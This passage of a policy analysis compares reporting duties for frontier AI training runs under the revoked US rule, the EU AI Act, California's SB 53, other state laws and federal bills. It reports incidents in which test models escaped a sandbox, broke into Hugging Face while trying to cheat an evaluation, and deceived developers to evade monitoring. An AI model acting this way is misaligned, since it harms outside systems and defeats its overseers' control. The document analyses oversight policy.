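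The defence rationale also affected how BIS expected to use the answers. The agency mentioned encouraging the development of certain models, deciding which were secure enough for defence products, and investing in ways to counter dangerous capabilities. It did not mention delaying a training run. Egan and colleagues thought the reports might lead to export controls on AI models. Most of these actions would take months or years, so BIS had little need for the answers before a run ended. Receiving some of them in August was therefore less of a problem for BIS than it would have been for a safety regulator.

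### Revocation, and the survey answers

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 101 days after the comment period closed. BIS had not issued a final rule by then and does not appear to have issued one since. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but never enacted, so no company ever had to send a quarterly notice.

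The 2024 survey is therefore the only part of the scheme that produced reports. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that the government had compelled the developers of the most powerful systems to report information, "especially AI safety test results". Commerce received answers from major developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. SIIA's comments suggest that some questions covered scores on standard tests, the conditions for pausing development and the role of outside evaluators.

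There seems to be no public account of how many companies replied, who read the answers or whether any official acted on them. When BIS announced the rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), it called the survey a pilot but did not say what it had learned. The proposal adds little. More than seven months after questioning the industry, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its thresholds, and it cited a public database kept by outside researchers for the size of existing models. Confidentiality may have prevented BIS from using the companies' answers, or it may not have learned much from them.

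The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but not necessarily the power to collect them, which BIS traced to the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order. The new administration could have sent its own survey, but it later chose a voluntary approach to finished models. Defense One (2026) reported that a June 2026 order encourages companies to give the government access 30 days before public release and forbids agencies to require licences or advance clearance.

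The AI reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, while the merger filing system has survived since the 1970s under presidents of both parties because Congress put it in a statute. A company that disliked the quarterly rule in autumn 2024 had good reason to wait for the election before building a system to comply with it.

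## The European Union's two-week notification duty

The US quarterly rule never took effect, but the European Union has required companies to report large training runs since August 2025. The duty is part of the AI Act, a 2024 statute, so it is harder to revoke than an executive order. It covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that can do many kinds of task and are about as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training takes more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of the US threshold.

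*Article 52*, as amended in July 2026, requires the developer to notify the European Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Notices go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

### When the two weeks begin

The duty to notify on learning that a model will cross the threshold is more important than the duty to notify once it has. If the two-week period began only when a model crossed the threshold, many notices would come too late to be useful. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples completes 10^25 operations in just under three days and could complete almost five times as many in two weeks.

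In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects a company to estimate how much compute a model will need before pretraining starts. The company can do this roughly because it has to plan a large run and reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the company must notify the Commission. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep track of its actual and expected compute, in case later training takes the total over the threshold.

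The developer's later work on the same model counts towards the total. A developer that used 7 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning would reach 1.2 × 10^25 and have to notify. The US proposal left room to count such stages as separate runs.

A company must notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold. This wording should cause less trouble than similar wording did in the US pathogen rules, because a company chooses how much compute to use and does not have to predict what an experiment will produce.

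The guidelines do not specify how long before pretraining the company must make its estimate. A company that made the estimate the day before could file 13 days into the run, when the example cluster would have completed nearly half of a 10^26 run. Filing that late might breach the duty to notify without delay, but the AI Office would need the company's planning documents to show when the company knew. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

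### A number and a method

Under the guidelines, the notice should include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an explanation of how the company estimated it.

A company can estimate training compute from its hardware, as in the example of the 100,000-chip cluster, or from the model's design. For the design-based estimate, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations.

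The notice for that model could fit in a few lines. The guidelines do not list the start date, the location of the chips, the security arrangements or the planned tests as part of the notice. An official would learn that a large run was coming, but not necessarily when it would end. The first email under the US proposal would have been about as short, but a second round of questions would have followed automatically, which Article 52 does not provide for.

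The compute figure helps officials sort the notices, because a run of 5 × 10^26 operations probably deserves attention before one of 1.1 × 10^25. It becomes a worse guide as companies learn to train better models with less compute. The Act lets the Commission add capability benchmarks to the threshold, but compute was still the only automatic trigger when the Commission published the guidelines.

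The maximum fine for failing to notify is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, compared with $10,000 under the US proposal. The Commission can also classify an unreported model on its own initiative, and the extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition.

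### Only companies that object have to forecast

A company may argue in its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If it does, the European Commission expects the notice to describe what the model can do or will be able to do, including actual or forecast scores on standard tests. The Commission's guidelines also strongly advise the company to explain the model's design, its training data and the tools the model will use. A company that accepts that its model is classified as posing systemic risk does not have to include any of this.

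As a result, the AI Office gets more informative notices about less important models. A frontier developer could hardly claim that its model is not among the most advanced, so it has no reason to object and sends only the compute figure and the method used to calculate it. A smaller developer whose model is just above 10^25 FLOP has a much better case for objecting, but it must send forecasts to support that case.

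The procedure handles those forecasts more carefully than the US rules on pathogen research handled scientists' predictions, because an AI company gets no exemption until the Commission accepts its forecast. The company has the burden of proof and must meet the full duties while it waits. Promising safeguards is not enough to get the exemption, because the guidelines still treat a dangerous model as dangerous when it has safeguards. If the facts change substantially after the Commission accepts the argument, the company has to notify again.

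### From the notice to the Model Report

Most of what the AI Office learns about a model comes later, through a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while companies that have not signed must show it some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

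The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets out these steps:

1. **Framework.** The company confirms a safety framework, its general plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. It must do so within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
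2. **Lighter tests.** During development, the company runs quick tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in the framework. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of compute or a stage of training.
3. **Full assessment.** Before the model goes on sale, the company analyses its risks in depth and decides whether they are acceptable.
4. **Model Report.** The company sends the AI Office the results and its reasons for going ahead.

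Suppose a company estimates its compute on 15 April, starts a 29-day pretraining run on 1 May and launches the model on 15 September.

| Date | At the company | At the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Estimates the compute | Nothing yet |
| 29 April | Prepares the run | Notice due |
| 1 May | Starts pretraining | Nothing new due |
| 27 May | Has to confirm its framework | Copy due by 3 June |
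| 30 May | Finishes pretraining | Nothing new due |
| June to August | Post-training, lighter tests and internal use | Results only on request |
| 15 September | Launches the model | Model Report due |
| 6 October | Model has been on sale for three weeks | Last date for a delayed Model Report |

The notice can arrive before training, but the test results are not due until almost 20 weeks later. Commitment 7 of the Code requires the company to write the Model Report before launch and to give the AI Office access to it "by the time" the model goes on the market. The company can therefore send the report on launch day, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim version. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but it can leave out the test results. Unlike in merger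 review, the company can launch without waiting for officials to read anything it has sent.

The finished report is much more useful than the notice. It must contain all the test results that matter for the model's severe risks, any available reports from outside testers, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, five examples would have only a 0.5% chance of including one, but the AI Office can ask for a much larger sample.

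The AI Office can also ask for some information before launch. Signatories must keep detailed records of the model's design, tests, results and safeguards, and provide them on request. The Code does not require the AI Office to wait for the Model Report, so an official who received the notice on 29 April could ask in June for the results of the lighter tests. How useful an early notice is depends heavily on whether someone makes that request.

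In its framework, each signatory must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or probabilities. The AI Office therefore learns when to expect a riskier model from a company, but not which training run will produce it. Companies that already have a framework may have nothing new to send four weeks after a notice, because they only have to update it when circumstances change and review it at least once a year.

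For serious incidents, the Code sets the kind of deadline that EcoHealth's grant lacked. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties apply throughout the model's life, including training.

### Models used only inside a company

The Act's duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells them to notify the AI Office about models "to be placed on the EU market". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe should notify the office before training, but it may not have to do so for a model it trains solely to speed up its own research.

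Under the FAQ, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that sorted customers' insurance claims would probably qualify even if no customer used it directly. A model that only helped to design the company's next model is a harder case, since lawyers could argue either way about whether that work was essential to a product.

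The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of this kind "might constitute market placement" and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that companies needed more legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought the existing Act could not sensibly fail to cover a test model that escapes into the real world. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also considers the present rules adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

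For notification, Lagodinsky has the better argument. A decision after an incident can establish whether a company broke the law, but a company planning a training run needs to know beforehand whether it must file. The Code solves only part of this problem. Signatories promise to assess the risks of both using and selling a model, and the Model Report must describe how they have used the model to develop or test others. But that report is due at launch, so the AI Office might never receive one for a model used only inside the company.

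### Learning of an incident from a blog post

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation.

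Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its new powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese report on those powers (Gao, 2026).

The Commission disputes his account. An official told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI told the Commission shortly before it published and nobody told Parliament.

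In both versions, officials heard about the attack only after it had happened, and a notice under Article 52 would not have changed that. A compute figure does not help an official judge whether a sandbox is secure. Questions about the company's test environment might have helped, but the Commission could not yet compel answers. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* argues that the Act's security and incident-reporting duties therefore applied to it. The alliance adds that almost everything known about the attack came from the company responsible for it.

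### Enforcement since August 2026

The notification duty began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it. The Commission promised to work closely with companies that had signed the Code, and not to treat them as breaking their commitments if they did not meet all of them immediately. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, require a company to reduce risks and impose fines.

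Lawyers disagree about how far these powers reach. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that the AI Office could not keep a model off the European market and that fines were its strongest tool. Gao reports that the AI Office can require a company to withdraw a model. Gao's account fits the Act better, since Article 93 lets the Commission request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Scannell's point about fines still holds, because a withdrawal order would achieve little for a model that anyone could already download.

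The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

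Most of them were probably not answering questions about dangerous models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions. Virkkunen did not name them. She said that the questions covered:

- protection against theft of the model, whether by people or by an AI;
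- the access that outside testers receive, and how companies respond to outside safety recommendations;
- how companies monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission skipped some companies because it had already been in close contact with them. By October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). That month, Virkkunen said the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

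None of the topics Virkkunen described concerned the size or timing of a future training run, though some apply to models still in development. The Commission also does not appear to have published the number of Article 52 notices it has received, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies file before training, file late or object to their classification.

### Thirty-six people or a hundred

In June, Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In July, Stan reported that the unit, which is responsible for evaluating frontier models, had 36 people. The two figures may come from different dates or different ways of counting. Pisonero Hernández writes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support.

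In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter endorsed a staff of 100 for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. They also urged the Commission to copy the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates and approaches candidates in California in person. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

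Whether 36 people are enough depends partly on the threshold. The chairs wrote the Code for between five and 15 companies, which would give the unit at least two people per company. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. With 200 such models, each official would have to follow five or six, or two if the staff grew to 100. The chairs therefore wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or quickly excuse models that are no longer at the frontier. Doing so would cost much less than hiring and would let officials focus on the runs most likely to be dangerous.

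The chairs also worried that nobody in the AI Office was assigned to follow the latest technical developments, because its staff were always meeting urgent deadlines. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. An outside panel of scientists also advises the Commission, and held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped human control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Both give the AI Office more expertise, but part-time academics cannot check every notice.

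### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the law, to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must guard it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential material with a foreign regulator if an agreement ensures it will stay confidential there. US merger agencies generally need the companies' consent to share such material with foreign regulators.

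Article 78 covers what signatories send to the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code. The Code also treats statements about future products as subject to change, so a company should be able to give an honest forecast without making a promise. That may matter as much to its lawyers as secrecy does. Members of the scientific panel sign confidentiality declarations. Since 10 August 2026, separate rules have governed how the Commission obtains access to a model, appoints independent experts to examine it and protects confidential material in proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

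Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, which could conflict with this secrecy. If the Commission added each model as soon as a notice arrived, competitors would learn of projects months before launch. The same article protects trade secrets, so the Commission can presumably leave a model off the list until the company announces it. That would be reasonable, but nobody could then use the list to check whether companies file on time.

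### The case for a short notice

The Commission's documents and Virkkunen's comments suggest a good reason for asking so little at first: the notice only needs to start a conversation. The guidelines use compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily. They can submit that estimate and their method before pretraining, when they don't yet have test results. The notice reveals few secrets, and officials learn from it whom to call. The framework follows within weeks, and the AI Office can ask for anything else it needs.

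US merger review also begins with a short form, but officials must decide before a waiting period ends whether to request more information. The AI Office has no such deadline, and the training run goes ahead whether or not anyone reads the notice.

The value of a notice therefore depends on whether the AI Office follows up. In the invented example earlier, an imperfect warning was worth 3.1 units per run. Suppose the lighter tests during training are about as accurate as that warning, and the work of requesting and reading the results offsets 0.5 units of that value. A notice that leads an official to request the results is then worth 2.6 units. If staff have time to follow up only half of the notices, the average value falls to 1.3 units, and if they follow up none, it is zero.

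The Commission has obtained some information through close contact with companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, and Virkkunen considered some companies' earlier answers good enough to make a formal request unnecessary. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were not enough, and the Commission had to use its legal powers. The known requests followed cyberattacks and missing copyright information, and there is no public sign that an Article 52 notice prompted any of them.

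## US state laws and the federal bills of 2026

California's law doesn't require any company to tell the state about a training run, but it requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of the models they use internally. By contrast, EU officials should hear about a large training run before it starts, but they may hear nothing about a model that its developer never sells.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted related laws. Members of Congress proposed three serious bills in the second half of 2026, but none has become law.

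### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that many. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as it does in the EU.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to report on internal use.

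A company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a run, but SB 53 does not require it to file anything that day. The revenue test leaves a second gap. A startup with almost no revenue could raise several billion dollars, train a model of this size and use it only for its own research without having to send California a report on internal use. It would have to report serious incidents, but the fines in SB 53 apply only to large developers.

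### A summary with no set contents

Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing.

California's SB 53 sets no minimum contents for the summary. A company does not have to name the model, describe what its staff use it for or include test results, so a single paragraph might comply. Charnock and colleagues have proposed a specific list of what companies should disclose about internal use.

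The word "any" causes another difficulty, because a company that made no assessment during a quarter may have nothing to summarise. It cannot put off assessments forever, since every large developer must by law publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use. But the company decides when to do the assessments, and it does not have to report that it did none. An official who receives nothing one quarter has the same problem that NIH had with EcoHealth's missing notice.

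The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the summary covers. It includes only foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Doubling the speed of its developer's AI research would not by itself put a model in the summary.

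The summary can also arrive after the model has launched. In the earlier EU example, a company finished pretraining on 30 May and launched its model on 15 September. Suppose the company files with California at the end of each quarter. If its engineers began using the model in mid-June and the company assessed the risks of that use in July, the summary would be due on 30 September, 15 days after the launch.

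Once a summary arrives, the Office of Emergency Services can do little with it. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries. The office cannot order a test, demand the full assessment or delay a model. It must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

*Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, offers a different justification, which is that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that will help governments write better policy later. That is a fair aim, but SB 53 expressly allows the office to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, and it does not mention the internal-use summaries. The office may find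 another legal way to share the summaries, but if it does not, the lawmakers who need them will not see them.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

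- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

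The theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable until somebody gets hurt. This is a serious omission, because an early report could help the authorities find the thief before anyone uses the model to do harm.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would also be hard to fit into the list, because a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. The last category might apply if the models deceived OpenAI's own monitoring, but lawyers could then argue about whether the test was designed to provoke such behaviour. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an early federal draft did not require actual harm, but it left out deception by the model. Combining the two definitions would cover more of what officials need to know.

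An incident report need only give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use. The deadline is longer than in the EU's Code of Practice, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the government, which gives the state one source of information besides the company's own filings. A developer may not punish or silence employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Such a warning could arrive during a training run, when no filing is due.

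The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it. False statements about catastrophic risk are also violations, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This exception should make companies more willing to include honest forecasts that might turn out wrong.

### The first year of filings

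There seems to be no public count of the summaries or incident reports that companies sent to California in 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. This requirement does not cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn even how many companies file them.

Little is known about the technical staff either. The office mainly responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since moved there from the University of Oxford, so at least one person there has studied frontier AI regulation closely. The workload should be small. If ten companies followed the default schedule, the office would receive 40 summaries a year.

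Singer and colleagues expect California to need better ways of evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. Newsom began to go further in September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a stricter bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), his office's announcement, also mentions work towards an "AI kill switch". In November the office released next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Binding standards would give officials a reason to read the summaries, because a summary could then show that a company was breaking a standard.

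The state's Department of Technology must also recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will cover them. Any future duty to announce a training run would require developers to know this in advance.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office to supervise developers and requires them to report incidents, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The new office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long experience supervising companies that are reluctant to share information.

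New York's definitions are close to California's. FPF explains that in both states, the revenue test applies only to large developers, and a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident. Most kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, so New York might also not be notified of a stolen model or a break-in that injured nobody, despite its faster deadline.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent third party to audit AI companies' safety practices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found no other US jurisdiction with such a requirement. An auditor could check whether a company really assessed its internal models when it promised to, which a California official who has only the company's summary cannot do. But an audit of a company's practices is not a good way to learn that a particular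 training run is about to produce a dangerous model.

More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The main burden on companies may be reporting the same incident to several states. SB 53 lets California accept incident reports made under a federal rule at least as strict as its own, but it has no such provision for reports made to another state.

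### What federal officials see before release

The federal government has no general right to see an unreleased model. The June 2026 order invites companies to give the government access 30 days before launch. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order targets the models with the strongest hacking abilities. National security agencies can examine these models but cannot block their release.

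On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a framework for the reviews. It did not release the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using them, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

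*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. The large companies had already seen it, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. A secret test has one benefit, which is that a company cannot train its model to pass questions it has never seen. That is a reason to hide the questions, but it does not justify hiding which models qualify, what companies must hand over or how long a review takes.

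On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a second arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is nonbinding, and it contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

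By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Companies face no penalty for missing the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor who monitors models during development could learn a great deal before release, but whether the government would learn it too depends on what auditors have to report.

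These arrangements may have more force than their legal status suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already treat the voluntary review as a form of permission, which would give officials influence over launches. But nobody outside could see what standard the officials apply or challenge a decision in court.

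### Three bills in Congress

All three federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in when officials would see a model and who would test it. The table compares them with SB 53 and a legislative outline by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Moment | Contents | Recipient | Power to act |
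|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Assessment of internal use by a large developer | Every three months by default | Summary with no set contents | California Office of Emergency Services | None over the model; attorney general can seek fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Depends on developer's size (July version) | Ongoing assessments, plus incidents | Safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | New Commerce regulator | Block dangerous models |
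| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | Before release | Findings of independent verifiers | New Commerce regulator | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment | Before either | Results of the government's own tests | New Commerce regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Block release, limit the pace of development, order an emergency halt |
| Amodei's outline | Much stronger model | Before it helps build the next one | Risk assessments and test results | Auditors and evaluators inside companies | Block risky training, enforce a wait |

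The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version set duties based on the developer's size, including audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, noted that it would let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, and that it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

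Trahan has since revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a standard, officials who receive a worrying audit would have to decide case by case whether a model is dangerous enough to block, and they would lack the precedents that merger agencies rely on.

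Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would receive independent verifiers' findings while they could still act on them, and silence from the government would not count as permission. But a company could use the model internally for months before release, and it would apparently not need approval for a model it never released.

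The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier. Its sponsors, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) and then published a discussion draft. Government evaluators inside the companies would test each model before anyone deployed it, internally or externally. The Act would have required tests of Mythos Preview before the six weeks of internal use that preceded the model's announcement.

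The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To use this power, CAISI would need something like an in-progress notification, because it could not limit the computing used in a training run without knowing the company's plans beforehand.

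The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would have no regular way of finding out about a dangerous model that it could stop. At the pace that Cotra and colleagues measured in OpenAI's models in 2026, pretraining loss would improve as much in those 18 months as it would have in almost 11 years at the earlier rate.

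Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, which helps the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, but the president can still veto a bill. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Many AI companies use their newest model to help build its successor. If each model speeds up the work more than the last, the gaps between generations could shrink until nobody has time to test one model before the next is ready. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

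*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a legal "speed limit" on it as one of five elements of a federal law. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and government control over the pace of the frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Under the plan, a company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter on the plan, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

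The company could keep using its older models during the wait, so the next generation would be delayed by less than the full 60 or 90 days. Suppose people working alone would need 540 days to build the next model, and the old model doubles their speed. The table shows how long building the next model takes, counted from the day the new model is ready.

| Speed with the new model's help | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
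|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 180 days | 185 days | 200 days | 210 days |
| 5 times | 108 days | 116 days | 144 days | 162 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 65 days | 102 days | 126 days |

The delay equals the wait multiplied by (1 − old speed/new speed). A 90-day wait adds a sixth to the schedule if the new model is a modest improvement, but more than doubles the schedule if the new model works five times as fast. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, and officials do not have to predict when that will happen.

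The timing is also better than a wait before training, because testers would already have a model to examine. Sixty days is almost three times as long as METR had with GPT-5 before its release, and 90 days matches the normal limit for national review of risky pathogen research. Anthropic's own 14 days would be too short for most trials that compare people working with and without a model.

The proposal leaves difficult enforcement questions. A company could claim that its new model was only fixing ordinary software, even if its researchers use some of that software for training. It could also release a series of models, each slightly too weak to count as "much stronger" than the one before. If the company sold the new model during the waiting period, a rival might use it for AI research before the company could.

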